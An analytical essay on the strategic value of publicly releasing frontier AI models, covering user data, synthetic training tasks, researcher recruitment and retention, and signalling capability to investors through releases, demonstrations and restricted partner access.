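A laboratory can also have a model play the user. At Grok 4.6's list price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a conversation in which the simulated user reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about five cents. Half an hour of an expert's time costs roughly 800 times as much.

Models make unrealistically good users, however, because developers train them to be clear, complete and patient. They describe a problem in full, answer every question and rarely give up. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by training a small model to write the user's side of real conversations. They then had different simulated users bring the same mathematics and coding problems to GPT-4o. It solved 74.6 percent when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but 57.4 percent when the specially trained model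 did. The more realistic user was vaguer and spread the information over several messages.

A laboratory that relied on the ordinary simulation would have overestimated GPT-4o by 17 points and had fewer failures to learn from. The better simulator worked because the researchers had trained it on the real conversations in WildChat. Simulation can therefore make a limited amount of user data much more useful, but it requires some real data first. That data need not come from the strongest model, because the simulator learns how people write and what they leave out, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. The simulator would need updating when people start bringing new kinds of task.

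A simulated user also has no real aim. It can complain that a tax calculation is wrong only if its instructions contain the right answer, and it will never come back a week later because the tax office rejected the return.

### Tasks that a model writes and a program checks

For checkable tasks, a laboratory may not need a user at all. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent small programming problems and solve them. A typical problem gave the solver a short program and an input and asked for the output, and a computer then ran the program to see whether the answer was right. The model earned a reward as the solver for each correct answer. As the inventor, it earned

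*reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1*

where *s* is the share of attempts that solved the problem. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earned 0.875, and one solved in seven out of eight earned 0.125. Problems that were always or never solved earned nothing. The model thus learned to write problems just within its reach, and they became harder as it improved. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about ten points on average across a set of programming and mathematics tests, without seeing a single problem written by a person for this training.

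Researchers have also made synthetic tasks from real software. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes introducing bugs into working programs so that some of their tests fail, then having a model fix the bugs. The researchers produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 public code repositories. Nobody had to report a bug or write a fix, because the original program already contained the correct code.

Grok 4.6 is an example of how much laboratories now rely on generated data. SpaceXAI used generated data in supplemental training and for the worked examples that followed, even though it had access to one of the largest collections of programmers' records. User data supplemented these methods.

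Synthetic tasks teach a model to solve problems that have a definite answer, but they do not show which problems matter to people. A model can generate and repair a million broken programs and still annoy a programmer by rewriting a file she had asked it to leave alone, and tests will not catch this because the program passes either way. User data is most informative where synthetic data is weakest, so the two are better seen as complements.

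### Releasing a weaker model

A laboratory could release a weaker model, collect data from its users and keep the strongest model for itself. The public model might be an older one or a distilled copy of the private one. Gwern guessed that Anthropic was releasing a distilled copy. The public model would still bring in revenue and would take less computing power to run.

How much of the data would help the private model depends on which errors the two models share. Suppose people bring one million tasks to the public model, which fails at 20 percent of them. The private model would fail at 5 percent. These numbers are invented, as is the overlap between the failures:

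| | Private model would succeed | Private model would fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public model succeeds | 790,000 | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Public model fails | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The private model no longer makes 80 percent of the public model's mistakes (160,000 out of 200,000), so training it to avoid them would achieve little. But the laboratory can run the private model on the same prompts without showing anyone the answers. The private model fails at one in five of the 200,000 tasks where the public model failed, compared with one in twenty across all tasks. Complaints about the old model are therefore a good guide to where the new one may still be weak.

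Someone or something then has to judge the private model's answers. This is easy for code with tests and possible for questions where the user supplied the correct answer. But a user's complaint that the first draft of a letter to a grieving relative was cold is little help in judging whether the new draft is too sentimental. Prompts therefore transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one much better than users' reactions do.

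Preference data can go out of date as a model improves. *Llama 2*, by Touvron and colleagues (2023), describes how Meta collected human preferences between pairs of answers every week. A reward model trained on judgements of old answers could quickly become less accurate on new ones, so Meta gathered fresh judgements with the latest version before each new round of training. The later finding that a predictor trained on heart reactions could rank other versions of Meta's chatbot is more encouraging for reusing data, but those versions were similar to each other. Training a private model may therefore require people who see its latest answers, but they do not have to be the public, since Meta used paid annotators for Llama 2.

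The most serious gap is in tasks that people never bring to the weaker model. Users learn what a model can't do and stop asking. If the public model loses track of a project after an hour, the laboratory will receive few records of projects that last a day, and replaying old prompts won't produce them. The gap widens with the difference between the two models, so a laboratory will miss little by holding a model back for two months. If it holds back several generations, its data will reflect the needs of people used to a much less capable assistant.

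Competition limits the strategy too. If rivals release better models, demanding users, whose records are the most useful, will go to them first. Cursor's programmers could choose between several laboratories' models in the same menu. The public model has to be good enough that people with difficult work still choose it, even if it is not the laboratory's best.

The gap is smallest when the two versions share the same underlying model. Users' reactions to Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, also apply to Mythos 5.1, except on subjects where Fable's extra safeguards intervene. This arrangement is better for collecting data than releasing a distilled copy, but it gives up more secrecy because outsiders can use nearly all of the model's capabilities.

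### When does more data give a lasting advantage?

Even if a public release brings in data that no substitute can match, competitors may catch up. *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, models competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customers. In their model, the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve (how much better the product gets with each additional customer), how much data each firm starts with, and which firm customers expect to win.

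The shape of the curve can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose that the gain from *N* records is

*gain = G · N / (N + K)*

Suppose *n* records bring a gain of *Gn*/(*n* + *K*), where *G* is the largest gain that data could ever bring and *K* is the number of records that brings half of it. This formula is only an illustration of a curve that levels off. If the leader has 10*K* records and its rival has 2*K*, the leader gets 91 percent of the maximum gain and the rival gets 67 percent, a difference of 24 points. If both have ten times as much data, they get 99 and 95 percent. The leader still has five times as much data as its rival, but its advantage has fallen to about four points.

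If each doubling of the data brought the same improvement, a fivefold lead would keep its value however much data both firms had. A laboratory's returns from data could follow either pattern, depending on the task. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2020), Hagiu and Wright contrast smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's preferences within days, so a new competitor can soon offer one just as good. Driver assistance has to work in rare and dangerous situations, so more data stays valuable for much longer.

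For a language model, data on how people like an email to sound is probably closer to the thermostat, and data on failures that occur once in ten million conversations is closer to driver assistance. This suggests that usage data from a frontier release is valuable mostly for its rare cases and new kinds of task, since the billionth ordinary chat adds almost nothing. Jamison and Yu's estimate for open-weight models can't settle the matter, because it assumes a linear relationship between the number of outside developers and the next model's quality.

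Hagiu and Wright also distinguish between learning across users, where data from one customer improves the product for others, and learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that customer. Training Grok on Cursor's sessions is an example of learning across users, and an assistant remembering how a company names its files is an example of learning within a user. Both can protect sales. Learning within a user makes it inconvenient to leave, because the customer would have to teach a new assistant everything again.

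Only learning across users improves the model that a laboratory uses for its own research. A company's data could therefore give it a large advantage, with customers who never leave, and still help little in training its next model. Rivals can also copy learning across users more easily, because the improvement appears in answers that anyone can buy and a competitor can distill.

In the *Harvard Business Review* article, Hagiu and Wright also ask whether competitors can get the data elsewhere and how quickly it goes out of date. SpaceX could buy in months what Cursor had taken about three years to collect, so a head start in user data does not keep out a rival with enough money. Users' reactions to a model lose much of their training value once that model is gone. A laboratory that stopped releasing its best models would fall behind on fresh reactions almost at once, but it could recover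 fairly quickly by releasing one again. Its record of what people want, collected over years from older models, would lose value more slowly.

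## Do public products help a laboratory hire top researchers?

Few people have experience in training frontier models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the data company Zeki counted about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. The best of them can work almost anywhere. A successful public product might draw them to a laboratory, but so might high pay, plentiful computing power or the chance to work with someone famous.

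### Why a product might attract researchers

A product with hundreds of millions of users attracts applicants who would never have come across the laboratory's papers. This helps most in recruiting students and engineers from other industries. A senior researcher at Google already knows the other laboratories, and their recruiters know how to reach her. An older model can also keep a laboratory well known, so this benefit rarely depends on releasing the newest one.

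Researchers also want to join a laboratory that is likely to succeed. They can try a public model and compare it with its rivals, which is more convincing than a benchmark score the laboratory chose to publish. But a laboratory can also let outside evaluators test a private model, or show it to a candidate who has signed a confidentiality agreement, so public release matters more for people who have not yet thought of applying.

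Some researchers want the public to use what they build, and may leave if their employer refuses to release it. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had developed with a colleague, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Google later spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back as a co-leader of its Gemini models. But releasing a model does not guarantee that its developers will stay. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return, even though Gemini was a public product.

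A release also gives researchers a record that their next employer can check. Much of their work is confidential, but anyone can try the model they worked on. The record is vague, because a frontier model has many contributors and outsiders cannot tell who did what. A paper at least lists its authors, though this also helps competitors find them. The paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 authors, and 13 of them have since left the company, by Zeki's count.

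Researchers often receive part of their pay in shares, which a successful product can make far more valuable. DeepMind staff told Nolan that one reason for the departures was the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before the two companies went public. This benefit comes mostly from expected sales, and investors sometimes put a high value on a company with no product. It may also shrink after a company goes public, because new employees have less chance of getting shares before a large rise in price. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, as the blogger Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*.

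Withholding a model could also attract researchers. If a laboratory reserves its strongest model for its own staff, anyone who wants to do research with that model has to work there. On 19 May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and one of the best-known researchers in the field, announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on pretraining. At the time, only Anthropic's partners could use its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. He may have joined for other reasons, and Anthropic was selling other popular models, but keeping its best model from the public did not prevent the hire.

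### Who moves where

The most widely quoted figures on researchers' moves come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Using LinkedIn profiles, it found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire suggests that Anthropic may recruit more easily because engineers like to work for companies whose products they admire, and many admire Claude. It also credits Anthropic's culture, flexible working and the freedom it gives researchers, but did not measure how much any of these factors contributed. SignalFire has an interest in making its figures look revealing, because it offers the data platform behind them to its portfolio companies as a recruiting aid.

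The table shows SignalFire's retention figures beside Zeki's hiring figures. Zeki's cover only research and advanced engineering roles, whereas SignalFire's cover employees in general.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
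| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

Nearly everyone counted in Anthropic's 80 percent retention rate joined before the company had a public product. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023. Claude's later success may have encouraged these people to stay, but it can't have attracted them to the company. Retention also depends on pay and contracts. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their researchers.

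The ratios of moves between companies partly reflect their sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch to the other, five people would leave DeepMind for Anthropic for each one who went the other way. With those team sizes, SignalFire's 11 to 1, if it is a ratio of people, would mean that a DeepMind engineer was only 2.2 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire says that some of the imbalance is expected because DeepMind's team is larger and has been there longer.

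Zeki's ratio depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. If staff numbers grow by a share *g* in a year and a share *d* of the staff leave, the company must hire *g + d*, so

*hires per departure = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d*

If 10 percent of each company's staff left every year, the growth rates in the table would mean 16.2 hires per departure at Anthropic, 10.7 at OpenAI and 3.7 at DeepMind. These ratios would differ widely even though employees at all three companies were equally likely to leave. A company grows quickly when it has the money and the work for more people, and a successful product provides both through sales.

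DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring alone could explain the fall. If 10 percent of the staff left each year, the same formula implies that annual staff growth dropped from 110 percent to 10 percent. The 2023 ratio may also be too high, because Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind that April, and Zeki may have counted some of the transferred staff as hires.

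Even so, the departures from DeepMind fit poorly with the idea that public products attract researchers, because they happened while Google was turning Gemini into a mass product. Nolan asked three current and two former employees about the departures, and they mentioned rivals' offers of money and shares, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Five people are too few to represent the whole company, but having to build products was evidently one source of discontent for some of its researchers.

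More figures of this kind would not isolate the effect of release. A successful product brings in money for salaries and computing power, which attract researchers, who then attract others. Good researchers also make good products, so a laboratory that hires well will tend to have an admired model even if nobody joins because of it. A better study would follow people who have several job offers at once and record what they give up to take one.

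### What scientists will give up in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern did such a study of biologists. The difficulty, as Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, explains, is that the ablest scientists get the best offers in every respect. They may have both higher pay and more freedom to publish, which hides any price they pay for that freedom. These invented offers to two candidates show how:

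| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stronger candidate | $180,000 and $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Weaker candidate | $100,000 | $120,000 and $120,000 |
| Average of the three offers | $153,333 | $146,667 |

Either candidate would earn $20,000 less by taking a job that allows publishing. Yet these jobs seem to pay nearly $7,000 more on average, because the stronger candidate received more of the offers that allow publishing.

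Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. In simplified form, his equation is

*log(pay offered to person i by employer j) = aᵢ + β · Sⱼ + chance*

*S* measures how much the employer lets its researchers take part in open science, and *aᵢ* is a separate constant for each person that accounts for how employers in general rate that person's ability. The estimate of *β* was negative, so employers that allowed more science offered less pay. The result held when Stern left out universities, but it depended critically on including *aᵢ*.

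The study looked at postdoctoral biologists more than twenty years ago, and at papers rather than products. Still, it shows that researchers can value recognition and openness enough to accept lower pay for them. An AI laboratory might be able to offer both through papers while keeping its best model private.

*The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists in which some wanted a large increase in pay before they would accept an industry job that restricted publishing, while others would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. A public model might partly replace papers for the scientists focused on their next job, since it also gives them something to show an employer. It would do less for those who want other scientists to learn from their methods,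 because the laboratory can sell access to a model without explaining how it works.

The survey also found that more able and better-trained scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. If AI researchers are similar, a secretive laboratory will have the most trouble attracting the people it most wants. However, the survey asked about hypothetical jobs, and people may behave differently when an actual offer includes shares worth millions.

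### Fewer papers, more products

Since the success of ChatGPT, laboratories have been restricting what their researchers may publish. In 2023 Google decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. By April 2025 DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, though it said it remained committed to publishing.

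Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, since its recruiting got worse at about the same time. This is less convincing given where the people who left went. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of them went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, and both companies are secretive about their best methods. The internal designs of OpenAI's models are among its most closely guarded secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to discuss model architectures with them. People who moved from DeepMind to these two companies probably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish.

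When a laboratory publishes fewer papers, its public models make up more of what outsiders can see of its work, so they probably matter more for its standing among researchers. But a laboratory can also gain standing by publishing results without releasing the system that produced them. DeepMind became famous through AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in a televised match in 2016, although the public could never use it. This works if outsiders can check the result, as they can with a game or a mathematical proof. They can't easily check a claim that a private model has doubled the speed of a laboratory's research, though that achievement might impress researchers most.

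### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that money can make up for a weak release, at least for a time. In April it released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. OODA Loop recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited that summer for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, often making personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Altman claimed in June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei refused to match such offers. He said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that Anthropic's employees were staying anyway.

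Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (August 2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left. The underlying study, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, put Meta in the same group as Anthropic and OpenAI, although researchers admired Llama 4 far less than Claude or ChatGPT. However, the two-to-one ratio covers engineers throughout Meta, and most of that year came before the recruiting drive. Zeki's later, more relevant data show that 21 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta, more than went to OpenAI.

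If a laboratory with a weak model can still hire by paying more, the recruiting value of a good release is roughly the extra pay it saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta had to offer 100 researchers an additional $2 million a year each because of Llama 4's reputation. That would cost $200 million a year, on the scale of what a leading system costs to develop. The real premium would be hard to separate from what Meta would have paid anyway, because so many companies wanted the same people.

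### Hiring before there is anything to release

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has recruited without any product. By August 2026 it had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. It could offer them the chance to work with a famous scientist, a single purpose, and growing computing power. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

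Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* notes that Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta. In August one of SSI's investors said that its first model was about a week away, but in October Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its stated aim of building "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI has succeeded in hiring, but only on a small scale. Fifty people may be enough to pursue a new idea, but a company that trains and serves frontier models needs thousands, and a founder's reputation may not attract that many.

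Thinking Machines Lab had more trouble keeping researchers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for it in July 2025, before it had a product, and hired several former colleagues. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported within days that at least two more researchers were leaving, one also for OpenAI. By then the company had launched Tinker, a service for customising models, but had no frontier model of its own. Fortune took the departures as a sign that new laboratories struggle to compete with established ones. The lack of a model may have contributed, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, and the three men had worked there before.

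Many other researchers have left companies with famous products for companies with none. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 laboratories founded over two years, fewer than 35 percent of which had released anything commercial. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start one of them. Founders are a special case, though, because they own a much larger share of the company than ordinary employees do and have much more control over what it works on.

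### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek ought to be the best test of how a release affects recruiting. The Chinese laboratory was little known abroad until January 2025, when it published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, and became famous within days. If public models attract researchers, DeepSeek should have found it much easier to hire afterwards.

SignalFire left DeepSeek out of its retention figures because the company was too new, and Fortune points out that Chinese laboratories are not competing with American ones for the same people. The best-documented moves from American laboratories to China have been to much larger companies. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Wu Yonghui left DeepMind for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025, and that Yao Shunyu of OpenAI joined Tencent that December. ByteDance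 put Wu in charge of its foundation model research, and Tencent gave Yao control of its language models and later of its work on images, video and sound. Those roles are strong reasons to move whether or not the new employer has a celebrated model. Recruits don't always stay, though. Chinese media reported in November 2026 that another researcher, whom Tencent had hired from Singapore, had left after less than nine months.

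R1 may have brought DeepSeek many more applicants from Chinese universities, but nobody outside the company can tell without figures on its applications and hires.

### Releases that drive people away

A release lets a laboratory's staff compare their model with competitors' models, and if theirs is worse, the best of them may look for a stronger team. The frustration that DeepMind employees described in 2026 was partly about being behind. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June of that year, the same week that Shazeer left for OpenAI. Keeping a weak model private at least hides its weakness from other companies' recruiters, though the laboratory's own researchers will know.

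Product work also takes researchers' time away from research. DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors in the year to July 2026, some of them to projects related to Gemini, and several members of the AlphaFold team joined Anthropic that summer. John Langford, who had led a research group at Microsoft, resigned after the company moved the group into Microsoft AI, its product division. He wrote that the division's philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research", according to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*, and Microsoft has not publicly responded. Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data, which a company could also do without releasing them. But pressure to ship the next product leaves less time for research that may take years to produce results.

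Some people leave a laboratory because they think it is releasing models carelessly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which was also selling a chatbot, so he evidently did not object to selling AI products. SSI can appeal to researchers with similar worries by promising to put safety first.

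Keeping models in-house would not satisfy all of these critics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the race to build more powerful systems, which would continue even if nobody released them. Secrecy also causes conflicts. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this, and say they had been pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry and had raised concerns about new designs that could make models harder to understand. Researchers who want outsiders to be able to examine powerful AI may be even less willing to join a laboratory that withholds its best models than one that releases them too soon.

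## Does a release convince investors and partners more than a private demonstration?

Investors, like researchers choosing an employer, want to pick a laboratory that is ahead, but the laboratory knows far better than they do whether it is. Any laboratory that needs money will call its unreleased model impressive, so investors learn very little from the claim alone.

### Spence's argument

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) analyses this kind of problem. In its main example, employers can't observe applicants' ability, but they can see their education. Even if education teaches nothing useful, it can separate able applicants from less able ones, as long as able people find it easier. A degree would bring anyone the same higher wage, but only the able would find it worth the effort.

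A public release may sort laboratories in the same way. Suppose investors would value a strong laboratory at $100 billion and a weak one at $40 billion if they could tell them apart. The figures in this table are invented, in billions of dollars:

| | Strong laboratory | Weak laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value if investors think it is weak | 40 | 40 |
| Value if investors think it is strong | 100 | 100 |
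| Cost of releasing a frontier model | 5 | 80 |
| Value after a release, minus the cost | 95 | 20 |
| Cost of an impressive demonstration | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value after a demonstration that investors believe, minus the cost | 99.9 | 99 |

A release costs the strong laboratory some computing power and part of its lead. The weak laboratory would first have to build a model good enough to survive the public's tests, which is why its cost is so much higher. It is better off staying at $40 billion than ending up with $20 billion, so only the strong laboratory releases a frontier model, and investors can trust the signal. This works whenever

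*cost to the strong laboratory < gain from appearing strong < cost to the weak laboratory*

The gain here is $60 billion, which lies between $5 billion and $80 billion. A demonstration doesn't meet the condition, because a weak laboratory can spend $1 billion looking for tasks that its model happens to do well. Investors know this, so they discount demonstrations. If they think half of all laboratories are strong, they will value each one at $70 billion whether or not it gives a demonstration.

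The strong laboratory should also look for the cheapest action that meets the condition. If an outside evaluation cost it $0.2 billion, and a weak laboratory still couldn't pass without spending $80 billion, the evaluation would convince investors as well as a release would and cost $4.8 billion less.

A laboratory with a very good reputation may not need a signal. If investors are 95 percent sure that it is strong, they will value it at $97 billion without a release, more than the $95 billion it would be worth after one. This holds only if investors don't treat the lack of a release as a sign of weakness, which they might if every other strong laboratory released its models.

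### What tests show and what sales show

When a model is public, people outside the laboratory choose the tests. An investor can ask it to fix a bug that her own engineers failed to fix, while competitors and journalists look for its worst mistakes. They all learn what the model can do at the speed and price customers get, but only sales can show how many people will pay for it.

Anthropic's offering documents contain figures on customer spending that nobody could have learned by testing Claude. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it filed the public version, a Form S-1, on 26 October. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals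 about its soaring revenues* explains that net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending roughly $900, even after counting those who had left.

Sales are a less reliable guide to capability, and not all of them reflect lasting demand. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion, so that share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Competitors who pay to copy a model evidently think it is good, but they may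 stop paying once they have copied it.

Anthropic also told investors that individual users are a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. People try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. This is a benefit of public release, but it comes as revenue.

Investors can learn what users think of a public model before they see its effect in the company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi partly blames the models, since people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by only about 4 percent on the news, because people already knew that its models had fallen behind. This is one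 blogger's interpretation, but shareholders plausibly heard about the models' weaknesses from users weeks before they saw the effect on sales.

### When the laboratory chooses the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, could solve more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. No other model had reached 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of the problems, so OpenAI had not necessarily misreported its result. But an investor who relied on the first score would have been judging a system that customers could not buy.

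Laboratories can tune a model for a public leaderboard too. Before Meta released Llama 4, it entered an experimental version, adapted for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Outsiders noticed the difference within days because they could compare the two versions.

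OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was harder to dispute. On 19 July the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems under exam conditions, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs, and OpenAI published them so that others could check. It also said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the olympiad's own markers had given its model the same score, 35 points out of 42, which was the minimum for a gold medal.

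Published proofs don't show how the model produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that week that an AI system's olympiad score depends heavily on conditions such as how many attempts it gets and whether someone selects the best one. The announcement's effect on investors can't be isolated, because OpenAI released GPT-5 only 19 days later.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step.

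Publishing hundreds of new mathematical results with computer-checked proofs, without releasing the model, comes close to an ideal signal of a laboratory's strength. A weak laboratory could secretly hire mathematicians to write a few papers, but it could hardly produce hundreds of such results. The strong laboratory gives up little, since competitors who read the manuscripts still cannot query the model or train their own models on its answers to other problems.

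Much remains unverified, though, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award.

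Investors also need to know how often the model fails and what a success costs. If the 722 manuscripts came from 1,000 attempts at $1,000 each, each manuscript would have cost about $1,400. If they came from 100,000 attempts at $10,000 each, each manuscript would have cost about $1.4 million. The published proofs could be identical in both cases, but only in the first would the model be cheap enough for many other kinds of work. The proofs also wouldn't show that a bank or a hospital wanted to buy the model.

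### Mythos and its selected partners

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fell between a private demonstration and a public release. Anthropic chose the partners, but they could decide what to test. A bank's security team could run Mythos on the bank's own software and check whether the reported vulnerabilities were real. A weak model would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of about 50 large organizations. Giving them access was therefore more credible than calling the model too dangerous to release, since a laboratory could easily say the same of a model that was mediocre or too expensive to run.

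*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a blog post by eido-askayo (2026), reports that Anthropic extended access in June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic also said that many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Partners who accepted that estimate had evidence of only a short lead.

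Keeping Mythos from the public did not deter investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, with a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, while only partners were using Mythos. But Anthropic was also selling other Claude models and its revenue was growing very fast, so it is unclear how much Mythos influenced investors.

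Microsoft had access to the restricted Mythos model as a partner, which made it better informed than most investors. It later joined AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Nvidia and TSMC in investing a combined $26 billion in Anthropic through a private placement alongside the public offering in November, The Tech Portal reports. But suppliers such as Microsoft and Alphabet may also have invested partly to protect their own sales, because Anthropic has agreed to spend $31 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and $111 billion on Google's, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by Zvi.

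### Private access and outside evaluators

A laboratory can also let investors try an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. They can learn much more this way than from a staged demonstration if they bring an expert and tasks that the laboratory has never seen. Competitors also get no outputs to distill. But investors may have only a few hours with the model, while the public can test a released model for months. Existing shareholders who vouch for the model have a reason to want a higher valuation, and the next investor can't check what they saw.

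Private demonstrations are much less useful for persuading investors once a company is listed on a stock exchange. US rules generally prevent a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and insider-trading law then stops those shareholders from trading on it. Anthropic can still show a private model to a chip supplier during negotiations, but it needs public evidence to persuade the people who trade its shares.

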